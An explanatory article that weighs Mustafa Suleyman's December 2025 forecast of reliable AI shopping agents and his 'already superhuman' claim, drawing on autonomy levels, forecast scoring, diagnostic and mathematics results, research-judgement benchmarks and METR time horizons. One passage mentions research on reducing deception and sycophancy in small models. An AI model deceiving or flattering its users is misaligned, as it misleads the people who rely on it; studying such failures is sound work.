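# Claims that AI is already superhuman, and forecasts of when reliable AI agents will be in everyday use

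## A December 2025 forecast and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps. For example, it can order a present from a shop's website as well as suggest one, as a chatbot would. Leaders of companies that build agents sometimes predict when these systems will work well enough for ordinary people to use. Judging such predictions takes care, because an agent may be able to do a task long before it succeeds nearly every time, and it may become that reliable before many people let it do the task.

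One such date came from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who earlier co-founded the AI lab DeepMind and the start-up Inflection AI. He spoke in December 2025 to Mishal Husain, who hosts an interview show for Bloomberg. Çıtak (2025) describes the interview in *Microsoft’s AI chief says “superhuman” AI is already here*. Microsoft was experimenting with agents that book tickets and buy gifts by typing into a browser, clicking buttons and opening tabs. They sometimes made mistakes, such as buying a present for the wrong person. They were still in "dev mode", closed to the public, and they asked permission before going ahead. Suleyman expected them to work reliably in six months, or twelve, or eighteen at worst. "It is already superhuman," he said. He thought it "highly likely" that Husain would be buying presents with an autonomous agent by the next Christmas.

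Ma (2025), in *Microsoft AI boss Suleyman opens up about his peers*, dates the interview to Friday, 12 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) came out the day before, so the recording must be slightly older, but this barely changes the deadlines, which fall in June 2026, December 2026 and June 2027. The remarks were casual and not meant as precise terms. Judging by the chapter list of The Mishal Husain Show's *Mustafa Suleyman Isn’t Like Everyone Else in Silicon Valley*, they took up a few minutes near the start of a conversation that later turned to universal basic income, Sam Altman and dropping out of Oxford.

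Still, Suleyman made three separate claims, and they need separate tests.

"It is already superhuman" is a claim about the present, so anyone could have checked it that week, given a task, some humans to compare with and the conditions of the comparison. Suleyman named none of these. It is also unclear what "it" refers to. It probably doesn't mean shopping, since the agents under discussion were buying presents for the wrong people, and Çıtak takes the remark to cover only specific tasks. Suleyman was not claiming superintelligence, which he defined in the same interview as a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at all tasks.

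Suleyman's deadlines are for reliable performance, but he did not say what success rate would count as reliable. He had given a figure earlier, in a podcast with the investor Seth Rosenberg. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI*, he said that 80 percent accuracy was too low for new applications and that users need 99 percent to keep their trust. If those rates applied to whole purchases, someone buying twenty presents each Christmas would see about four mistakes a year at 80 percent and about one every five years at 99 percent. But Suleyman was talking about single outputs of a model, and a purchase takes many of those. He did not repeat the 99 percent figure to Husain, so it is only a reasonable guess at what he meant by reliable.

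The word "or" also makes the forecast harder to test. A forecast of six, twelve or eighteen months cannot be proved wrong until eighteen months have passed, so the state of AI agents in June or December 2026 could have confirmed it but not refuted it.

The Christmas claim has the clearest date but the vaguest content. In the interview it was only about Husain, who could make it true with one purchase or false by choosing to shop in person. Çıtak reports it as a claim that consumers *could* buy presents this way, which depends only on what is on sale and would be true even if nobody bought anything. Neither version amounts to everyday use, and Suleyman seems to have known this, since he also told Husain that it would be "a while yet before it's everyday". It would therefore be unfair to hold him to a prediction of mass adoption by Christmas 2026.

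Buying a present with an agent was already possible, at least for some people, when he spoke. By July 2025, Microsoft's *Copilot Actions* offered paying subscribers in the United States an experimental agent, and the first request on its list of suggestions was to order a bouquet from a florist's website. How to judge the Christmas forecast therefore depends almost entirely on what "autonomous" means.

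### How an agent works, and when it is autonomous

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field and finds no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as models that direct their own processes and use of tools. An assistant that stops to ask before every payment easily fits Anthropic's definition, but it fits OpenAI's only if "independently" is read loosely.

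There is more agreement about how agents work. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from its environment. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four parts. The model is the trained AI system that interprets the request and picks the next step. The harness is the instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule to flag any expense over $100. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a browser. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files and websites the agent can reach.

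To order the bouquet, the user types a request with a budget and an address. The model receives the request and the harness's instructions, then proposes a first action, such as opening the florist's site. Software carries out the action and returns the result. In Copilot Actions, the agent clicks, scrolls and types in its own browser on remote computers, and the result is a screenshot of the page. The model reads the screenshot and proposes another action, perhaps clicking on a bouquet within the budget. This repeats until the order is complete or the agent needs something from the user. Because each step starts from the result of the previous one, if the model misreads a delivery date on one page, the error can persist through checkout.

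Permission enters this loop as a design choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they separate it from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Their five levels follow the role left to the user:

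- an operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help
- a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over at any moment
- a consultant, who gives feedback and direction when the agent asks
- an approver, who steps in only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions
- an observer, who can watch the logs and switch the agent off, and nothing else

Feng and colleagues put Operator, OpenAI's browser agent of early 2025, at the collaborator level. Copilot Actions seems to be at about the same level, since users could pause it or take control of the browser, and it alerted them before buying an item.

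The line between supervised and autonomous is less clear than a list of levels suggests, because users also move it. Anthropic lets users of its Claude models set each kind of action to always allow, needs approval or block. Because people sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission, as Anthropic reports, a click on "approve" is weak evidence that they checked anything. For longer coding jobs, the company added a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises the company's study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users come to rely more on automatic approval but also interrupt more often when something looks odd.

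The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, a technical standard for purchases made by agents, provides a clearer test of autonomy for shopping. In its human-present mode, the user sees the final checkout, with its items and price, and approves both the checkout and the payment. In its human-absent mode, the user approves a set of constraints in advance, and the agent assembles a checkout that satisfies them and signs it with its own cryptographic key. AP2 calls only the second mode autonomous. By that test, the agents Suleyman described in December 2025 were not autonomous, since they always asked first. For the Christmas forecast to come true in any interesting sense, Husain would have to set a budget and a recipient and leave the final choice and the payment to the software.

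Suleyman also spoke of autonomy in a much stronger sense. According to Çıtak, he said later in the interview that AI systems that set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously might emerge within five to ten years. This is consistent with the Christmas forecast, because a shopping agent that picks the scarf by itself is still working on a goal that someone else gave it.

### What makes a forecast checkable

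A forecast can be scored if it has a deadline, a probability and a resolution criterion, meaning a stated test for judging it right or wrong. Suleyman gave deadlines, and something close to a probability for the Christmas one, but he gave no resolution criterion.

A usable test of the Christmas claim might be whether, by 25 December 2026, Husain has bought at least one present in a transaction where an agent chose the item and completed the payment, and no person approved the final checkout. Dropping the last condition would make the forecast far easier to fulfil, while replacing Husain with a tenth of American adults would make it far harder. All three versions are fair readings of "buying presents with an agent", so one has to be chosen before the result is known.

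A criterion for judging the deadlines must also specify how much help the agent may have. Feng and colleagues propose a test of how much help an agent needs. The evaluator sets a required success rate and first runs the agent alone. If the agent falls short, the evaluator adds user involvement one level at a time until it reaches that rate. An agent that got 80 percent of purchases right by itself and 99 percent right when its user checked each basket would meet Suleyman's 99 percent bar only with supervision, and he never told Husain whether he meant with or without it.

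The forecast's probability also needs a number, because people read "highly likely" in different ways. Some professions have fixed the phrase's meaning for that reason. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out a scale on which it means roughly 80 to 90 percent. Suleyman presumably wasn't using that scale, but the range is close to ordinary usage, so 0.9 is a reasonable figure to work with.

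The usual way to score such a number is the Brier score. For a single event it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who shrugs and says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Confidence therefore earns a little when it is right and costs a great deal when it is wrong.

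Squaring the error also removes any reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and announces p should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 0.6 and announces 0.9 should expect a score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.24 expected from announcing 0.6. Nobody scores forecasts made in an interview, where a more confident number makes a better story.

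A forecast with several deadlines needs a probability for each. A hypothetical forecaster might give reliable agents a 0.3 probability of arriving by June 2026, 0.7 by December 2026 and 0.95 by June 2027. If agents met the standard in October 2026, the squared-error scores would be 0.09, 0.09 and 0.0025. With these probabilities, the forecaster can be penalized for the early dates, which is not possible with "six, twelve or eighteen months".

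Suleyman's remarks also fit together less well than they seem to when expressed as probabilities. If Husain will buy presents with an autonomous agent only once such agents work reliably, the chance that they work by Christmas 2026 must be at least as high as the chance that she uses one to buy presents. If the chance that she does so is 0.9, the chance that reliable agents arrive later is at most 0.1, and that includes the period up to June 2027 that he allowed for. Either he was more optimistic in his Christmas answer than in his deadlines, or he thought she might use an agent that still made mistakes.

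One outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is any good, because an event with a 90 percent chance fails to happen one time in ten, and a lucky guess scores as well as a well-reasoned one. A record of many forecasts can show calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90 percent likely come true. Calibration alone is not enough, though. If 30 percent of product launches arrive on time, a person who answers "30 percent" to every question about a launch is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in predicting which launches will be late. That person's average Brier score would be 0.21, and a forecaster who could tell the punctual launches from the late ones would do better.

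### What a date for everyday use depends on

The date when AI agents enter everyday use depends on a series of conditions, and evidence that one is met is only weak evidence that the next is. The first is capability, which a single successful demonstration can establish. In this sense, an agent that has bought one correct present is capable of buying presents.

Reliability takes many attempts to establish, and it matters more when people supervise less. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* relays the experts' concern that people have less control over what agents do, so unreliability can become a major problem. Someone can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may order the wrong item and have it shipped before anyone notices.

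Adoption depends on more than reliability. In *Agents of action*, a short piece of predictions for 2025, Suleyman argued that people who doubt what AI tells them will limit what they use it for, and listed integration with "myriad other systems" among the hurdles for agents. Users also have to understand what they are delegating. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants did not know when they should take over from the agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

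The probabilities of these links multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of capable agents by some date is 0.95, the chance that they are reliable if they are capable is 0.8, and the chance that people use them routinely if they are both capable and reliable is 0.5. The chance of everyday use by that date is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38.

The numbers also depend on the forecaster's own judgement. Suleyman had already told Rosenberg that consistent agents might take another two years and two more generations of models, and in his predictions for 2025 he called AI that acts for its users "right around the corner". The head of an AI division sees new capabilities before almost anyone else, but sees much less of how strangers will behave with their own credit cards. Someone in that position could easily give the 0.95 when the question was about the 0.38.

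## What "superhuman" means and which claims hold

Suleyman said that AI "is already superhuman" after Husain asked whether founding two AI companies gave him faith when an agent fails. In the transcript that Bloomberg published, he gives his three deadlines and ends with that remark. It reads as his reason for the deadlines, implying that AI already has the ability, so a dependable product must be close. That is a good reason only if AI is superhuman in some definite sense that is relevant to whether an agent buys the right scarf.

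### Four meanings of the word

People call an AI system superhuman when it beats the best human at one task, as chess programs have done for decades. They also use the word when a system beats typical experts under test conditions, or when it is faster, cheaper or broader than any one person. Some reserve it for a system that would beat everyone at everything. These are very different achievements. An agent that reads four hundred scarf listings in a minute is faster than any human shopper, but it can still send the scarf to the wrong person.

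The best-known attempt to organize these meanings is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It sorts AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. A narrow system handles one task or a small set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are fluent in it. The examples below come from the 2023 paper.

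| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
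| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

General-purpose models have improved considerably since 2023. But a general system is rated at a level only if it performs at that level on most tasks, so one brilliant result doesn't raise its rating. "Superhuman" also has a strict meaning here. A system that beats 99 out of 100 skilled adults is rated "virtuoso", though it would be called superhuman in many press releases.

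In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead distinguished three ways a mind might surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Much of what looks superhuman about today's agents comes from modest advantages in speed or numbers. A company can run a thousand copies of a model overnight, but if every copy misreads the same delivery date, all the presents they order will arrive late.

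Suleyman's standard for superintelligence is outperforming all humans combined. That is higher than even the last row of the table, where Morris and colleagues require only that a system outperform each human individually. The difference matters a lot in medicine, because a system could outperform every doctor in a hospital and still do worse than the hospital's staff working together. It hardly matters in chess, because a program that beats every grandmaster would probably beat a committee of them too.

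Later in the interview, Suleyman estimated that machines would become more capable than humans at most work sometime in the next 20 or 30 years, though he added that it "might come much sooner". So "already superhuman" can only mean superhuman at some things. The more prominent dispute in 2025 was about AI that matches or exceeds humans across the board. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that company leaders were predicting such AI, while over three quarters of respondents to a survey by an association of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. The computer scientist Kristian Kersting attributed the leaders' predictions to investments that "have to pay off". He may be right about the motive, but the survey doesn't address claims about particular tasks, which have to be tested by comparing AI with particular humans.

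### Which humans, and under what conditions

Around 2020, AI systems overtook the human scores on SQuAD and SuperGLUE, two popular tests of reading and language understanding, and claims of superhuman language ability followed. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* Often people had answered only a small sample of the questions, while the systems took the full test. The people were mostly crowdworkers given brief instructions and a handful of examples, while the systems had trained on thousands. Many papers did not report what the workers earned, so nobody could tell how hard they had tried. Some answer keys also contained errors. A system can learn to reproduce recurring errors from the training data, while a careful reader loses marks for correct answers.

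Newer comparisons depend on the same choices, including which tools people may use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by how long skilled people take to do the tasks the models can complete. *WeirdML time horizons* compares METR's human baseline with one for WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience and let them use language models on some of the research tasks. The WeirdML baseline assumes a median AI researcher working without AI help. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same model looks less impressive when compared with them.

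METR's experts had also never seen the code they were working on, as *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes, and someone who knew it might have been faster. The experts' speed is roughly the right baseline for a firm deciding between an AI and a new contractor, but not for one thinking of replacing the engineer who wrote the code.

Whether AI outperforms experts also depends on what the experts are allowed to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The human side of the comparison was unusually careful. Each researcher chose the failure they felt surest of fixing and had up to eight hours per idea, under the same constraints as the AI, and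 a second expert reviewed every submission. But the researchers submitted only written proposals, whereas in ordinary work they would test an idea, see it fail and try a better one. The result is impressive, but it shows AI ahead of experts' considered first ideas and is weaker evidence about experts who have a laboratory and a month to work.

The choice between the average person and the best one can move the bar furthest, and here a little arithmetic helps. If n people drawn at random from a profession attempt a task, and performance reflects skill and not luck, the best of them will on average stand at the fraction

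n / (n + 1)

of the way up the profession. The best of three is typically at the 75th percentile, and the best of nine at the 90th. To get a typical winner at the 99th percentile, an evaluator has to recruit 99 people, which almost nobody can afford.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used a stronger baseline than most. The test measures experimental taste in AI research, meaning how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from the results. A separate coding agent carries out the experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the score. Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, and the model cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The 95 percent interval on that factor of 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead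 is probably real but could be small. With about three experts per task, though, the best attempt is at roughly the 75th percentile of the expert pool. In the terms of *Levels of AGI*, a model that beats it is competent and may well be expert. The result can't show that the model is superhuman, however large the margin, because nobody tested the best researchers.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

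Suleyman made one specific superhuman claim to Husain. He said Microsoft had systems that diagnose any rare condition found in the literature "significantly better than human performance", with fewer tests and at lower cost. The published basis for this claim is MAI-DxO, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*.

The benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The diagnostician sees a short summary of the patient, then at each step can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases only the findings the diagnostician asks for. If the diagnostician orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result consistent with the case. Each test and visit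 adds to a running bill. At the end, another model grades the diagnosis against the published one.

For this exercise, MAI-DxO sets up a language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best separate them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After each round, the panel decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

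With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, MAI-DxO got 80 percent of cases right at about $2,400 each. A more expensive configuration got 85.5 percent. Twenty-one practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20 percent, at about $3,000 a case. Microsoft's headline claim was that its system was four times as accurate as the physicians. But o3 without the panel scored 79 percent, at about $7,850 a case, so the accuracy came almost entirely from the general-purpose model, and the panel mainly reduced the cost.

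The physicians could not use search engines, reference works, colleagues or AI, though Microsoft acknowledged that normal practice allows books and colleagues. All of them were generalists, who would normally refer cases like these to a specialist. They also saw only the most recent 56 cases, a sensible precaution because the AI might have been trained on the older ones.

An earlier Google study gives some idea of how much the missing tools would have helped. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues gave clinicians complete case reports from the same journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. The clinicians' lists included the right answer about 36 percent of the time when they worked unaided and 44 percent when they could search. The task was easier in some ways, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but a gain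 of that size would close only a small part of the gap between 20 and 80 percent. Access to the right specialist might close it, but neither study tested that.

The system also could at best tie with all human doctors combined, because the answer key consists of correct diagnoses that doctors reached in all 304 cases. The set left out patients with little or nothing wrong with them, so the exercise doesn't measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

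A strong claim of the second kind still holds: the system did better than typical generalists who worked on very hard cases without their usual tools. The claim about "any rare condition found in the literature" goes well beyond that. When Suleyman announced the result, independent peer review was still under way and clinical trials were to start "soon".

### Problems that no human had solved

Open problems in mathematics offer a much cleaner baseline. If a problem has been open for decades, every living mathematician has been free to work on it with any tool, and solving it would have brought them fame. The complaints about crowdworkers and missing textbooks don't apply. There is also no answer key until someone writes the proof, so an AI can outdo all human mathematicians combined by solving the problem first.

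In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any positive ε once n is large enough. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported that month, an internal OpenAI model disproved this, so for some fixed δ above zero, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs exist for arbitrarily large n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the argument.

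In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and a day later had it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

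That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false switches to satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth of this general kind. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

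The strong sense of "superhuman" does hold in 2026 for particular problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The three results came from models that also write code and answer email, unlike Stockfish, which only plays chess. All three came after Suleyman spoke in December 2025, so they don't show that the strong sense held then. At least two came from models that ordinary customers could not use.

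They also give little information about how often such models succeed, because laboratories announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the failures. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a failed proof uses some computing time and is rejected by a checker. But the success rate matters a great deal when someone generalizes from these results to tasks where nothing checks the output before it is used.

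### Where experts still lead

METR tested this in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans they tested. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

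Yet the same summary describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with not one design being useful, so the bar is presumably lower than what a METR researcher would want to use. Either way, models have improved at evaluation design but aren't yet good at it, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

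In a second test, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026, *TASTE*) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agreed with the preferred answer an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

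The human figure needs as much scrutiny here as in medicine. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored AI-generated proposals. At first they agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only the judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. This is a reasonable way to find questions that have an answer, but it means the 77 percent measures human performance on pairs chosen because one of the researchers found the choice clear. And because human preference is the answer key, a model with better judgement than the researchers would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

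On this evidence, the models made errors rather than simply having different, or even better, taste. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, which is an error whatever their taste. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the affected pairs, but there were only 18 such pairs.

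Other tests of research judgement find related weaknesses. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took experiment designs from published papers, planted a methodological flaw in a copy of each and asked models to pick the sound version, so the right answer doesn't depend on taste. Opus 5 got 77.9 percent. Some of the shortfall is due to the test itself, since human checkers judged about 14 percent of the items invalid, but the models also tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific or more conventional. That kind of polish misleads people too. The abstract gives no human score for comparison, so the result is better evidence that the models are unreliable than that they are worse than people.

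Models also do worse than human researchers at writing proposals, which is a separate skill from judging them. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. An idea that nobody pursued might still be excellent, but experts who did not know which ideas came from AI also rated the AI's unmatched proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers.

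TasteVal, where Opus 5.5 beat the experts, seems to suggest the opposite. The difference is probably feedback. In TasteVal the model runs an experiment, sees the result and designs the next one, and a final score measures how well it did. TASTE has no experiments to run, so the models that do best with feedback get none, and they do much worse.

Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier, after a 2023 experiment with management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues found that consultants with GPT-4 did much better work on most of the assigned tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right on one that looked no harder but lay outside the model's abilities. Performance can also vary widely within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers the company's own use of agents, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*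 (2026) reports from it that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

Part of the explanation is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the method works best where a computer can do the scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. The division of labour inside OpenAI in September 2026 was similar. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, according to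 OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

### From "already superhuman" to "soon reliable"

In its strongest form, Suleyman's argument is that the hard part of building an agent is intelligence, which the models have. On this view, purchases go wrong because of problems in execution, such as a missed button, a slow page or a forgotten address. Engineers are good at fixing such problems once the underlying ability exists, the argument goes, and usually do so in months rather than decades.

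There is real evidence for this view. MAI-DxO cut the cost of o3's diagnoses by about 70 percent without any change to the model. Fable 5 went from 48 to 60 percent on TASTE just by reasoning for longer. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which asks models to separate sound research proposals from unsound ones, models under ordinary instructions approved about 65 percent of the unsound ones. Under instructions to be much more critical, they approved about 15 percent. The ability to spot the flaws was there, and the usual way of asking had left it idle. (The harsher instructions presumably also sank a good many sound proposals, because the overall score rose only from about 49 to 57.)

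Where a machine can check the result, an occasional success even turns into a reliable one almost mechanically. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, and a perfect checker discards the failures, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, thirteen attempts give it a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is roughly why a model that fails at most open problems can still be very useful to mathematicians.

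A shopping agent can use some of this. Software can verify that the price is under the limit, that the address matches and that the shop promises delivery by the 24th, but not that Aunt Ruth will like the scarf. Buying is also hard to retry, because thirteen attempts would place thirteen orders. Finally, the formula assumes that failures are independent, but an agent that has misunderstood which aunt is meant will repeat the mistake on every attempt.

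The argument uses "it" for two different kinds of AI. In December 2025, AI was superhuman at chess or, with generous rules, at diagnosis, but the AI expected to become reliable was a browser agent that could "buy the wrong thing". The argument therefore assumes that ability spreads from task to task, and the jagged results suggest that it spreads unevenly at best. Baig and colleagues found Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol near chance at judging proposals when both models were at the frontier on general tests of agents. If great strength at one kind of research work predicts so little about another kind, it is a weak basis for forecasting when AI will shop reliably.

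Some progress does transfer. The models that prove theorems are general ones, and improvements in following instructions or reading a page probably help everywhere. METR's earlier work on software tasks found that messy conditions, such as irreversible mistakes and unclear criteria for success, hurt AI more than people, but also that AI was improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. That supports Suleyman's view of the direction of progress but not his eighteen-month forecast, since an agent that starts further behind and improves at the same rate takes longer to reach the same level.

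He had just made a better argument when he said of the shopping agent itself, "It can do it. It doesn't always get it right." An agent that sometimes completes the task is much better evidence about that task than any AI success in medicine or mathematics. The relevant question is then how long agents will take to go from sometimes succeeding to nearly always succeeding, which this evidence doesn't answer.

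Superhuman ability isn't necessary for buying presents either. A friend with a list and a credit card very rarely sends a present to the wrong person. An agent could match that by taking ordinary care with every order, without being better than any person at any task.

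## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

The best-known evidence of how fast AI agents are improving is a chart from METR. It plots the length of tasks an agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, against the model's release date. With a logarithmic vertical axis, the points lie close to a straight line, so it is tempting to extend the line to predict when agents will complete longer tasks. Anyone defending Suleyman's forecast of six, twelve or eighteen months with numbers would probably start with this chart.

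### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which begins with 170 tasks that a computer can score. The shortest 66 take between one and thirty seconds and are single steps of a programmer's work, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to thirty hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

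METR then timed skilled people doing the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. For 21 tasks METR had no human times, so its researchers estimated them.

Each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and METR counted each run as a success or a failure. It then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

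p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each agent has two fitted parameters. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

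Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon, h, of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2), or 77 percent. On a four-hour task, its chance is 23 percent. Its chance is 80 percent on a task of about 12 minutes, which is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real agents, whose 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

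The last step is to fit a straight line through the horizons of the best models:

log h = a + b × (release date)

The doubling time is log 2 divided by b. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

The chart shows how long tasks took people who did not know the code, and an agent may need far less time for the same task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do everything a newcomer could do in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

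### What the measurements show so far

| Published | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 1 hour | about 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 2.8 to 12.2) | 196 days since 2019; 131 days since 2023; 89 days since 2024 |
| Early 2026 | about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (interval 5.3 to 66) | |
| November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 3.6 months |

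The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. The new tasks also changed the estimates for existing models, though the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the trend line since 2023 became steeper, and the doubling time for that period dropped from 165 days to 131.

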